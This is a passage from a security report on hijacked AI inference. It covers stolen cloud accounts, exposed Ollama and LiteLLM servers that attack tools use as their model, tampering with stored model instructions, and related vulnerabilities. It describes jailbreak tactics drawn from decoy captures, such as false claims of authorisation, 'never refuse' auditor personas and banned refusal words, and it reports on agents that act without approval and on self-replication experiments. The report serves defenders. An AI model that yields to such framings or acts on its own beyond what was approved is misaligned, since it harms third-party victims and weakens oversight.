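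According to Unit 42, many customers are ordinary developers looking for cheap access, and some live where the providers restrict use. Sysdig reported in 2024 that people also sold access to users banned by a provider and to entities in sanctioned countries. Unit 42 adds that competing states could use the stations to train their own models on the output of better ones.

Google uses the name "LLM Mixers" for gateways that pool and resell unauthorised access in this way. The pooling hides where each request came from. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, some groups now specialise in breaking into accounts while others run the gateways. In one investigation, Google saw two groups working together.

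### An open server compared with a stolen cloud account

Access to a stolen cloud account is usually worth far more than access to an open server. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, draws on incidents investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Sysdig estimated in 2024 that losses could exceed $100,000 a day, and investigators have now seen losses on that scale. TechRadar says the bill can reach six figures in minutes, but the passages Muncaster quotes from Google's report refer to hours and days.

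| | Open model server | Stolen cloud account or key |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly small open-weight models | Whatever the account can use or switch on, including the most expensive commercial models |
| Who pays | The owner, through electricity and lost capacity | The account holder, usually for each token |
| Limits | The speed and memory of one machine | The provider's rate limits and any spending cap the customer has set |
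| What might alert the victim | Slow replies and high processor use | A usage alert, an unfamiliar service or the bill |

Some open systems belong in the right-hand column, such as a gateway that holds a company's keys and perhaps an Ollama server signed in to Ollama's cloud. The people running the machines GreyNoise watched were presumably looking for such gateways when they sent requests for Claude and GPT-4o.

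*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Google's cases, intruders switched on model services that the victim had never activated, so a company can be billed for AI even if it doesn't use any. One way intruders got in was by using valid credentials from public GitHub repositories. Unit 42 also describes malicious software packages that copy keys from developers' machines, and Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes keys that developers have left inside finished apps.

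Intruders have found ways around rate limits, which restrict how much an account can use in a given time. In one of Google's cases, the intruder selected premium models and kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get past the limits. The intruder also checked the victim's billing page to track the cost. In one incident, an intruder made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. An open server that generates 30 tokens a second would need about 96 days to write 500,000 replies of 500 tokens each.

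The bill is a more reliable warning than anything an open server produces, but it can arrive late because many providers charge for usage at the end of a billing period. According to Unit 42, an intruder with a privileged account can also remove spending limits and turn off usage alerts and logs. In some of Unit 42's cases, criminals added exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes, and charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims found out.

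The owner of an open server gets no usage bill that would reveal a stranger's requests. Electricity costs rise a little and the machine slows down, but the owner can easily blame both on something else. The owner might never notice a stranger who uses the server only at night.

### What borrowed inference is worth

An open server's output is worth little at market prices. At 30 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a small model on an ordinary graphics card, a server would produce about 2.6 million tokens in a full day (30 × 86,400). The 5,000 capable hosts in the SentinelLABS study, with their average uptime of 87%, could together produce about 11 billion tokens a day (5,000 × 0.87 × 2.6 million).

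That total is close to a maximum, because it assumes that every host responds and that outsiders use it constantly. If only the 1,500 or so servers that answered Censys' test questions are usable, the total falls to about 3.4 billion. A server that handles several requests at once could produce more, and one without a graphics card would usually produce much less.

Prices for hosted models of this size vary and change quickly. At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, one server's daily output would be worth 26 cents, and the output of all 5,000 would be worth about $1,130. Some victims in Google's cases each lost nearly 90 times that total in a day. Even if hosted models cost ten times as much, all 5,000 servers would produce only about $11,300 worth of text a day.

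Someone running an agent would save somewhat more, because a commercial provider also charges for the text that the agent resends. If the server processed 13 input tokens for each output token, the same day's work would cost about $3.60 at the assumed price. The server would actually do less in a day, because processing input also takes time.

The owner could easily lose more than the outsider saves. A graphics card that draws 300 watts all day uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $1.08 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Commercial providers can charge less for the same work because they process many customers' requests together on better-suited hardware.

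These figures also make it doubtful that a reseller could earn much by selling small models under their real names. At the discounts Pillar reports, a reseller would earn between 10 and 16 cents for a server's entire daily output, and would have to keep replacing servers that disappeared. Sugue describes a competing offer of unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. The seller could afford that price because a victim company was paying almost $1 million in model costs. Covering those costs would have taken more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions.

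A reseller would earn more by passing a small model off as an expensive one. In 2024, Sysdig used an average price of $16 per million tokens to estimate losses on Amazon's service. At that rate, the same daily output would have a list price of about $41. Unit 42 warns that transfer stations may send customers' prompts to inferior models, and someone relabelled the SANS decoy with more desirable names. Neither account shows how common this fraud is, but the fraud would give resellers a reason to want small open servers.

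Saving 26 cents a day is a weak motive for someone who just wants to use a small model. Free access matters more to people who can't pay a provider, perhaps because of sanctions or because they have no suitable card, but even they have other options. Intezer describes malware that relies on the free tier of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. That tier requires no credit card, but it does require an access token, which a provider can normally cancel if someone misuses it. Anyone with a decent graphics card can also run the same small models at home, without an account or any outside limit.

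Open servers also let outsiders use many machines at once, with no account for a provider to close and no hardware to buy. For people whose requests a commercial provider might block, these advantages seem to explain the use of open servers better than saving money does. The visitor who wanted an erotic novel could have been drawn by either the price or the lack of restrictions, and a decoy's logs can't show which. Outsiders also can't be sure that an open server keeps no records, since the decoys recorded everything described here. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that between March and May 2026 three operators used its decoys to supply the model for offensive tools, including two that run penetration tests autonomously.

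## Open models as the reasoning engine of attack tools

In 2026 three security companies, Sysdig, Zenity and Symantec, each caught outsiders connecting attack software to an open model server or a decoy that looked like one. The software ran on the outsiders' side and used the borrowed model to decide what to do next. The published records show a good deal about how these tools work, but none shows an attacker relying on a borrowed model to break into a real victim's systems.

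### How the work is divided

An attack tool of this kind works like any other agent. The outsider's software stores the goal and the results so far, and it runs the programs that scan networks or send web requests. It prompts the model for each decision in a fixed format and acts on the answer.

Suppose the tool needs to identify a program on the target. Many servers send an unstructured line of text naming their software when someone connects. The tool passes that line to the model, which returns the maker, product and version as separate fields. Ordinary code then looks up the product in a list of known flaws, and the tool asks the model which flaws are likely to apply. The model server handles only text and never connects to the target.

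The target and the model's owner therefore see different parts of the attack. The target's logs contain the address of the outsider's machine, or of a relay in front of it, and nothing that leads to the model server. The owner sees a busier machine and perhaps a log of requests from an unfamiliar address. Blocking the model server's address wouldn't help the target, since no traffic comes from there. If the owner closes the server, the outsider can enter another server's address in the tool's settings and continue.

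### A tool under development

Clark gives the fullest record of such a tool, which Sysdig watched on an open Ollama server. The tool first connected on 12 June 2026 and worked for about eight and a half hours. It returned two days later for three more sessions totaling about six and a half hours.

The tool divides an attack into roughly ten stages, each with its own instructions and a strict answer format. Early stages identify the target's software, match it to known flaws and pick out promising parts of a website. Other stages write a test for a flaw, choose which files to read or look for a way to gain administrator rights. A controller runs the sequence until the tool can execute commands on the target. The most-used stage, which ran well over a hundred times, extracts passwords and keys from captured files. The earlier stages must therefore have worked at least some of the time, unless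 the author was feeding the tool sample files.

The author seems to have learned where language models are unreliable. The controller can choose only from a fixed set of actions, and ordinary code builds the technical inputs that a model tends to get wrong. In one version, the model may only propose an attack, and a separate program checks whether it worked. The tool saves each successful attack as a template, so it can run further commands without having the model work out the attack again. It also labels text from the target as untrusted, to stop a web page from giving the model new instructions.

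Sysdig observed the tool as it was being developed. Software identification, flaw matching and the controller appeared about three hours into the first session. Password extraction followed that evening, and stages for sorting through a copied database appeared in the last ninety minutes. The instructions for reading web pages went through three versions, each reused word for word dozens of times before the author replaced it. On 14 June, all the stages were present from the first requests.

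Every target was on a private network. At first the tool attacked practice applications that the operator had set up under invented names. On 14 June it began targeting an address range used by Hack The Box, a service where people practise breaking into machines. Clark concedes that the intention is unclear and that the tool "could be used for legitimate activities", though using the server without permission is illegal.

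Clark's post also dismisses the tool's repeated statement that its tests are authorised, calling it a way to keep the model cooperative. The statement probably served that purpose, but it may also have been true. People are allowed to attack their own practice applications, and the model server is the only thing this operator clearly lacked permission to use. The evidence fits a student, or someone building a commercial testing product, as well as it fits a criminal.

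The tool requested at least seven models by name. Four were open-weight models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the largest was a version without its safety training. The other three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can't run on an Ollama server. Clark concludes that the tool can work with any provider and that the operator had simply replaced a paid service's address with the free server's. The operator may also have hoped the server was a proxy that forwards requests to a paid account, as the operator GreyNoise watched apparently did. The post doesn't report which models answered or how good the answers were, so it is better evidence of how someone would use a borrowed model than of how well the model would perform.

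A month earlier, Sysdig had documented an AI agent that got from a single software flaw to an internal database in four moves. Sysdig couldn't see where the agent's model ran. It could have run on a paid service, the attacker's own machine or someone else's server.

### A live target and two trial runs

Zenity Labs places its three cases between March and May 2026, but the dates it gives for them are all 19 or 20 March.

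Only one case had a live target. Someone sent an Ollama decoy the full instructions of Strix, a well-known agent for penetration tests, which are simulated attacks meant to find weaknesses. The instructions told the model to continue for at least 2,000 steps, never ask permission and keep the tool's name out of its traffic. Most of these instructions seem to be Strix's standard text, which anyone who installs the tool would send, but the operator chose the target, an established French auction site.

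The operator kept telling the agent to retry, which suggests that a person was present and that the agent was not succeeding. Zenity Labs says its sensors blocked the attempt before it could finish. *Proof Over Prediction*, a Zenity company post about the same decoys, describes the incident more strongly, as an example of outsiders using exposed endpoints to attack live third parties. The decoy could record only an attempt, because any hostile traffic to the auction site would have come from the operator's side, where Zenity couldn't see it. Neither post says whether the site had agreed to a test.

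The Strix prompt was 140,000 characters long, or about 35,000 tokens at four characters a token. That is more than eight times Ollama's default context limit, and raising the limit takes memory that a small server may not have. On a typical open server, the model would probably have lost most of its instructions or answered very slowly.

A day earlier, a different operator had connected a desktop chat program to an Ollama decoy, checked which models it had and sent it descriptions of 150 tools from HexStrike AI. HexStrike AI is an open-source MCP server, included in the Kali Linux toolkit for security testers, that lets a model direct scanners, password-guessing programs and software for attacking cloud systems. The tools would have run on the operator's side. The operator named no target, and Zenity Labs concludes that the operator was setting up and testing.

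The remaining operator used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a LiteLLM decoy that accepted a placeholder key. In 18 requests, the operator replaced Codex's usual instructions with ones casting it as an auditor with full legal authority who must never refuse or add warnings. The new instructions also gave suspicious tasks innocuous names. Zenity Labs thinks the operator meant to reverse-engineer websites, especially how they sign or encrypt requests. But the operator's own messages were only greetings such as "hello", so this too was a trial run, although the post's introduction describes the agent as already helping with such work.

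### An agent told to run for 100,000 steps

In the summer of 2026, a Symantec decoy received much more ambitious instructions. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was to scan for targets, break into them, steal credentials, install software that mines cryptocurrency and reinfect compromised machines. The request defined about 74 tools for this, including some for managing a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

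The agent also looks for exposed models to run on, including self-hosted servers, AI gateways and MCP servers. To overcome a model's refusals, the agent's instructions present reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work, give the model a fictional character devoted to the operator, and ban words it might use to refuse (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). An open model without safety training wouldn't need such persuasion, so the operators presumably hoped to reach commercial models through other people's gateways.

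A day later, a second request arrived from a different address, containing a disguised command for the model to decode. The command was a script for installing mining software, apparently on camera servers. A plain model server would have returned the decoded text without running it.

Symantec's researchers say the stolen model "plans and drives the attack". This fairly describes the design, but the decoy executed none of the tools, so the capture doesn't show whether the agent can complete an attack. The figure of 100,000 steps in the prompt isn't evidence that the agent can run that long, either. If a small server generates 30 tokens a second and each reply takes 100 tokens, 100,000 replies would take nearly four days. The record of earlier steps would exceed the model's context window long before that, unless the software kept trimming it. The researchers say that none of the techniques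 are new and that the danger lies in combining them, because an operator then needs less skill.

Captures like these are a small part of what decoys record. Symantec recorded more than 127,000 requests, and Markovic writes that most came from visitors looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. In Lenhard's four-week experiment in late 2026, only about 6% of 11,312 addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. One visitor told the model it was an unrestricted attack engine, then asked only for a two-word reply.

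### What a small model can do

Most open Ollama servers run small, compressed models. Tests from 2026 suggest that these models can carry out single steps of an attack but struggle to complete a whole attack unless the surrounding software handles much of it.

*Pen-Strategist* (2026) compared how well models choose the next step in a penetration test. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was right 51% of the time, compared with 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best commercial model tested. The gap was wider when the models had to pick the right tool server for the step: Llama was right 14% of the time and GPT-5-mini 34%. Commercial models have improved a lot since these versions, so the gap is probably larger now.

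A model trained specially for the task chose the right step 83% of the time. Differences in accuracy at each step compound over a long attack. If an attack required five correct choices in a row, with no retries, Llama would succeed about 3% of the time, Gemini 11% and the specially trained model 39%. Real tools can retry a failed step, so they would do better.

Against an easy target, a small model can be nearly as quick as a commercial one. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs against a single vulnerable machine, using three commercial models and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a size common on exposed hosts. In successful runs, the first working exploit typically came in the fourth to sixth round, and Qwen took about one and a half rounds longer than Claude and Gemini. Nearly four in ten Claude runs ended early because Anthropic's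 service was overloaded, which is unrelated to the model's skill.

None of the four models kept refusing once the software had repeated that the test was authorised. This weakens one apparent reason for using open servers, which is to avoid refusals, since a claim of permission was enough for the commercial models too. Avoiding account bans seems a better reason. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and these were only some of the accounts it banned in that period.

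Good software can make up for many of a small model's weaknesses. Earlier small models did badly at gaining administrator rights on Linux machines, even with human guidance, according to *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026). *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) lists typical failures of models that fit on one graphics processor: retrying failed attacks, losing track of passwords they found earlier and writing code with errors.

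The researchers built software that splits the job into phases, stores discoveries and supplies technical instructions when the model needs them. With this software, a model running on a single graphics processor gained elevated access to an average of 23 of the 33 machines in a test network over seven days. The tool Sysdig captured uses some of the same methods, such as separate stages and ready-made inputs, which makes it more plausible that the tool could use a small model effectively.

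The result doesn't carry over directly to an 8-billion-parameter model on an office computer. Guan and colleagues had put a known kind of weakness on every machine in the network, and a single graphics processor can be a data-centre card with far more memory than most exposed hosts have.

### Stronger models behind gateways

An exposed gateway that holds a company's key to a commercial provider can give an outsider access to much better models. Wiz found fewer open LiteLLM gateways than there are open Ollama servers that answer prompts, but one gateway with a working key to a leading model could be more useful to an attacker than hundreds of small models.

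Attackers use commercial models when they can get them. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Cisco's Talos group collected from attackers' machines running products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Because the analysis is about cloud-based AI, it can't show how many attackers prefer open models.

A more capable setup doesn't guarantee success either. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker who used an agent with a DeepSeek model against real organisations. The agent automated the search for targets and weaknesses, but its attempts to break in without human help stalled at first.

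Requests sent through a gateway also get some of the oversight that an open model server lacks, because the provider can check them for abuse. But they arrive under the owner's account, so if the provider suspends it, the owner loses the service along with the outsider, who then looks for another gateway.

### When the outsider is a program

Some outsiders already let software choose which server to use. Zenity describes a group that ran five AI sub-agents on a schedule. The group's error logs showed that, after it had used up its paid credits, its routing software was using a Zenity decoy as a fallback. Someone had presumably added the decoy's address to a list, but the software could then use it without anyone choosing it each time.

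In another session, someone running Codex with its most permissive settings accidentally sent its traffic through a decoy, exposing a scanner for open LiteLLM gateways and some of its results. Coding agents appear to help find open models as well as use them. Zenity doesn't say whether this was the same Codex user who sent the auditor persona.

AI agents have also carried out at least one large intrusion by themselves. Cyber Magazine (2026) reports that Hugging Face took three days to discover and eject a group of agents and had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

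There is no documented case outside a laboratory of a program that spreads by itself and does its reasoning on open model servers. Symantec's agent comes closest. Its instructions were to keep finding and infecting new machines, but the capture contains no evidence that it infected any.

Guan and colleagues tested a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Over 15 runs, it broke into an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4, in up to seven generations. The paper says it "successfully exploited 73.8% of the network", but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure seems to be the number of machines it broke into divided by the number of vulnerabilities it identified.

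The worm ran its model on the machines it infected. It installed a copy on each one that had a graphics processor, and the others sent their queries to those copies. It also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers this stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it could operate unnoticed, because the researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable and left out features that would hide the worm.

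*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, tested whether a model could break into a machine, copy its own files there and start a working replica. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse, and a 122-billion-parameter one in 9 of 47. The larger model refused in 77 further runs, so it succeeded in 7% of all its runs, compared with 27% for the smaller one. *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since found that small models can set up model servers on several kinds of hardware, which would remove one practical obstacle to this sort of copying.

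A worm that used models on open servers would have to carry only ordinary code and a way to find the servers' addresses. If it carried its own model, it would have to send far more data and find machines with hardware that could run the model. At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, which takes 18 minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection. But a worm that used open servers would depend on machines that disappear, answer slowly or turn out to be decoys, and most of their models would be weaker than the ones in these experiments. Guan and colleagues and Palisade Research both used programs that carried their own models, so how well a worm would work with models on open servers remains untested.

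## How owners lose control of the machine that runs the model

Sending prompts to a model changes little on the owner's machine, but many model servers also let outsiders who can send prompts add, alter and delete models. Some AI software has flaws or features that let outsiders run commands on the host. In other cases, intruders first break into an organisation's cloud and then set up a model there.

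### Five degrees of control

| What the outsider can do | What makes it possible | What the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model | An open port and no login | Slow replies, a busy processor, a model loaded when no staff are working |
| Read data | Functions that show a model's settings, or a flaw that leaks memory or reaches internal services | Often nothing, except odd requests in a log or connections to unfamiliar machines |
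| Change or delete models | Management functions that need no login | New or missing models, changed dates, a full disk, strange answers |
| Run commands on the host | A flaw that permits remote code execution, or a feature designed to run code | Unfamiliar programs and outgoing traffic, unless the intruder hides them |
| Remain after a restart | Command access used to install a service or scheduled task, or a changed model saved on disk | The same activity returning after a reboot |

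An outsider doesn't have to work through these in order. An open Ollama server allows the first, the third and part of the second, even if its software has no flaw. An open Ray cluster, described below, lets an outsider run commands straight away.

An outsider can sometimes make lasting changes without running commands on the machine. Ollama's standard container setup stores models outside the container so that they survive an update. An outsider's changes to those models survive too, so an owner who suspected an intrusion and rebuilt the container from a clean copy would still have the altered model.

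### What an open Ollama port offers besides inference

Ollama's command-line program sends its requests to the same interface that applications use, so that interface has to support everything an owner might want to do. A caller can download a model, build one from uploaded files, copy it under a new name, display its settings, upload it elsewhere or delete it. None of these actions requires a separate administrator permission. This is convenient for one person with a laptop, but it lets anyone who can reach an open server manage its models as the owner would.

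Adding a model is probably the most common change outsiders make, since Rapid7 found signs of outside access in many servers' model lists. An outsider might want a stronger model than the owner's, or one without safety training. The server downloads the new model over the owner's connection and stores it on the owner's disk. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up about 35 gigabytes, so fourteen of them would nearly fill a 500-gigabyte disk.

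Owners rather than strangers may have created some of the GPT-4o entries that Rapid7 saw, because Ollama's documentation suggests copying a local model under an OpenAI model name for software that requires one.

If an outsider deletes a model, applications that request it get an error. The owner can usually download a public model again, but a company that trained its own version and kept the only copy on the server would lose it. An outsider could also take a copy of a private model. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a write-up by the data security company Cyera, reports that Ollama could upload a model to any outside server the caller named.

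### What a changed model does to the owner's users

Replacing a model could do more harm than deleting it, because the applications keep working. Ollama stores standing instructions with each model, and a caller can build a new version under the existing name with different instructions. The purchasing department's application would still request the same model and get a fluent summary of the contract, but under the new instructions the summary might leave out penalty clauses or describe one supplier favorably. The model's weights would be unchanged, so it would answer ordinary test questions as before.

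Ollama uses a model's stored instructions only if a request contains none, so changing them has little effect on an application that sends its own. Such an application can still be affected by a change to the template, which is also stored with the model and turns each list of messages into the text the model receives. An altered template can add words to every request. An outsider could also replace the weights with those of a model trained to behave differently on certain subjects.

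The risk is greater when the owner runs an agent on the server, because the owner's software carries out the model's tool calls. An outsider who controls the model's instructions could then affect a mailbox or a database without having a login to either.

An owner can detect a replaced model by checking the model list, which shows each model's size, the date it last changed, and its digest (a fingerprint calculated from its contents). New instructions produce a new digest, but the list helps only if the owner recorded the old digest or notices the changed date.

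There doesn't seem to be a published case of an outsider misleading an owner's staff in this way through an open Ollama server. Most of the visitors that decoys recorded wanted a working model, so they had no reason to spoil it. Someone targeting a particular company would have a reason, and would try to hide the change. Staff could also be misled this way through a vLLM server whose weights a stranger can change.

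### Bleeding Llama, a memory leak in Ollama

In May 2026 Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let attackers use the management functions to read other people's conversations. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

Each Ollama model file includes a count of the numbers it contains. When a caller asks the server to convert a model to a different precision, the server reads that many numbers and rewrites them. Before version 0.17.1, it didn't check the count against the amount of data in the file. If the count was too high, the server read on into neighbouring memory and saved what it found there as part of the new model. An outsider who had requested the conversion could then have the server upload that model to a machine they controlled.

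Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. Go, the programming language Ollama uses, normally stops a program that attempts one. The flaw was in a part of the code where Ollama's developers had bypassed that protection.

Cyera demonstrated the leak on a server where three people were chatting with a Llama model. It recovered their prompts, the standing instructions of other models and the machine's environment variables, the settings passed to a program when it starts, which often include keys. The text of a request can stay in the server's memory until something overwrites it. Each request repeats the earlier conversation, so a single leaked request could contain most of a chat. Cyera adds that some engineers connect Ollama to coding agents such as Claude Code. The server then also handles the output of the agent's tools, which can include source code and passwords.

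Cyera's claim that an attacker can extract the entire memory of the Ollama process goes further than its evidence. In the demonstration, the file's stated size was a million numbers, which at two bytes each is about 2 megabytes, a small part of a server's memory. An attacker could presumably repeat the request or ask for more, but the write-up doesn't show a full extraction.

Cyera also puts the number of exposed servers at about 300,000, without explaining how it counted them. That is well above even the cumulative count by SentinelLABS and Censys. Cyera wrongly claims that Ollama is open by default, which may have contributed to the high estimate. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) repeats 300,000 as the number of servers the flaw likely affects, although servers that had already updated to 0.17.1 were no longer vulnerable.

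According to Cyera's timeline, Ollama acknowledged the report of the flaw on 25 February, 23 days after receiving it, and shared a proposed fix the same day. It left the researcher to request a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams and scanning tools use to track a flaw. The researcher warned that users wouldn't know the update was urgent if Ollama released it without calling it a security fix. MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system, had not resolved the request two months later, and the researcher turned to another body that could assign a number. The CVE record appeared on 1 May.

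For about nine weeks, owners could install a fix without knowing that they needed it. Anyone who studied the change in Ollama's public code could have worked out the flaw. Cyera doesn't report any attacks that used the flaw, but an owner would have had little chance of noticing one. The only traces would have been an upload to an unfamiliar server and a new model in the list, which the outsider could have deleted.

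*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) advised owners of Windows machines to install the fix but turn off automatic updates, because the Windows updater had separate flaws that could let an attacker run code. Those flaws had no fix when the advice appeared on 10 May.

### LMDeploy and the 13-hour attack

LMDeploy is a toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory for running language models, including ones that accept images. A user can give such a model the web address of a picture, and the server fetches it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found that LMDeploy would fetch any address it received, including addresses on the owner's internal network. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, could let an outsider send requests through the server to machines that only the server could reach.

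The most important of those addresses is the metadata service, a local address on a rented cloud machine where programs can get temporary credentials to the owner's cloud account. An outsider who can make the model server request those credentials, and can read the reply, gets access to the account without running a command. The Hacker News lists theft of cloud credentials first among the possible consequences. Reading the reply may be difficult because the image loader expects a picture, and Amazon's newer version of the metadata service rejects simple requests of this kind. Even without a readable reply, an outsider can learn which internal services exist by checking which addresses respond.

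GitHub published the flaw on 21 April 2026. Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit it on its decoys 12 hours and 31 minutes later. In one eight-minute session, the visitor used the image loader to scan the network behind the server. The targets included Amazon's metadata service and Redis databases, according to a summary by the cloud security company Aviatrix.

The session shows that the visitor knew how to exploit the flaw, but a decoy can't show how many real servers visitors had tried by then or whether anyone obtained a working credential. The visitor's speed still matters to owners, because an organisation that installs updates weekly will take three and a half days on average to install a new one, about seven times as long as this visitor needed.

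LMDeploy's developers acknowledged the flaw and fixed it, in version 0.12.3 according to Aviatrix. The announcement of the fix alerted owners but also showed attackers where to look, whereas few owners or attackers noticed Ollama's quiet release in February. The owner of an open LMDeploy server would have seen only a few requests containing internal addresses where a picture should have been, and connections from the model server to parts of the network it had never contacted before.

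### From a model server to a command line

Unlike these two flaws, an earlier one in Ollama let an outsider run commands directly. In 2024 Wiz reported that Ollama didn't properly check file locations named in a model it downloaded. A hostile model could make the server write files where it shouldn't, and Wiz used this to run its own code. Again the outsider started from an ordinary management function, the one that downloads models. Ollama fixed the flaw within days.

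Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing work, such as training and running AI models, across many machines. Its job interface accepts programs and runs them on the cluster. For years it did so without checking who sent them, so anyone who could reach the interface could run code there. Security researchers reported this as a critical flaw in 2023. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a flaw, saying that running submitted code is Ray's purpose and that owners should keep the cluster on a closed network that only trusted people can reach.

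That is a reasonable description of how Ray was meant to work, and it resembles the argument of Ollama's founder that logins belong in a separate proxy. But owners often got no warning, because the flaw is labeled "disputed" in the public record and some scanning tools skip disputed entries. There was also no corrected version to install, so keeping Ray up to date did not make owners safer.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that intruders had been using open Ray clusters for at least seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. They mined cryptocurrency and collected passwords and keys from the machines. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which the intruders used hijacked clusters to find and attack others. They scheduled tasks to relaunch their software after a restart, and limited the mining to about 60% of the processor so that the machines wouldn't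 seem overloaded. By then Oligo counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, though some may have been duplicates or decoys, as with the largest counts for Ollama and LiteLLM.

Anyscale eventually changed its approach. After the first campaign, it released a tool for checking whether a cluster was open to the internet. In late 2025, Ray gained a built-in check for a secret token, which owners at first had to turn on.

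### The Open WebUI intrusion of 2025

Open WebUI, the chat interface, also runs code by design. An administrator can add a "tool", a piece of Python that extends what the model can do, and the documentation warns that tools can run any code on the server. Sysdig reported in June 2025 that an intruder had added a malicious tool to an installation that was reachable from the internet and gave visitors administrator access without a login.

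The tool downloaded mining software and reported back to the intruder through Discord, a chat service. To keep running after a restart, it registered itself as a system service with a name that suggested an updater for PyTorch, a common AI library. An owner checking the services on an AI machine could easily have overlooked it. The tool also used two small programs to hide the miner from the usual list of running processes. An AI model seemed to have written much of the script. A Windows version also stole credentials.

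The intruder wanted the host for its processors and used Open WebUI only as a way in, without needing the owner's model. The case shows how quickly an open administrator page can lead to full control of a machine. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Marr's later check found very few Open WebUI installations without a login. Intruders have since reached hosts through other AI products, including LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra, where the stored credentials are often more valuable to them than the processors.

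### UNC6508 and the model inside the victim's cloud

A suspected Chinese espionage group broke into an organisation's cloud and then installed a model there. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) covers the group under the name UNC6508.

*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the hackers put an open-weight model directly into cloud environments they had already breached. They got computing power at the victim's expense, and no AI company could see their prompts. A commercial provider can ban an account it catches planning an intrusion, but when the model runs inside a victim's cloud, only the victim can notice the activity.

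This arrangement also avoids most of the drawbacks of open servers. The group could choose its own model and hardware, didn't have to share them with strangers, and knew that the machine wasn't a decoy. But it had to break into a cloud account first, which most of the people who send test messages like "hi" to Ollama servers can't do.

Press accounts differ in how certain they are about the case. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) writes that UNC6508 "is suspected" of it, and Ticong also calls it a suspicion. Gizmodo and ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* present it as something Google observed. The more cautious wording seems safer, because in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Google says only that the group "continues to research" AI tools, including open models that it runs locally. The National CIO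 Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* notes that China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations. None of these accounts names the model, gives the number of victims, or explains what the group used the model for.

The coverage doesn't explain how UNC6508 got into these clouds, and there is no evidence that it did so through an exposed AI service. The group's earlier intrusions, which go back to at least 2023, targeted medical, academic and military research organisations in North America, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America*. Ticong reports that the group repeatedly attacked REDCap, software that researchers use to collect study data. In one case it installed malware that captured passwords and survived software upgrades, then used a stolen administrator account to forward selected emails to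 itself. Some of these intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. ITPro describes the two activities as one campaign against US medical facilities that used breached clouds to host a model, but the REDCap intrusions and the hosted model may have involved different victims.

An owner could notice graphics processors running without an approved project, new cloud servers or a higher bill. Ticong points out that research organisations already use a lot of computing power, so an extra model is easier to overlook there than in a law firm. Changing the stolen password wouldn't remove the model, because servers and scheduled jobs the intruder created keep running, which is the cloud account's equivalent of surviving a restart.

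Criminals have done something similar for the computing power alone. In April 2026 an intruder used an exposed GitHub access token to enter a company's cloud. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that the intruder switched on the company's AI services, set up software for reaching models, created new machines and asked for a higher limit on graphics hardware. An owner might well see that last request, since cloud providers often handle such increases through a form or a support ticket. In this case the way in is known to be the leaked token, not an open model server.

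### A credential campaign in under six hours

Google's September report also describes a criminal who used a victim's cloud as a base for attacking others. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the intruder, who Google believes wanted money, broke into an organisation's cloud and built a set of AI agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a file of agent instructions. The agents had prepared playbooks, written as ordinary text documents, on how to scan for weak systems and collect credentials.

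The agents then managed the scanning, fixed problems and switched between network addresses without an operator. They collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The attack traffic came from the victim's addresses, which made it look legitimate.

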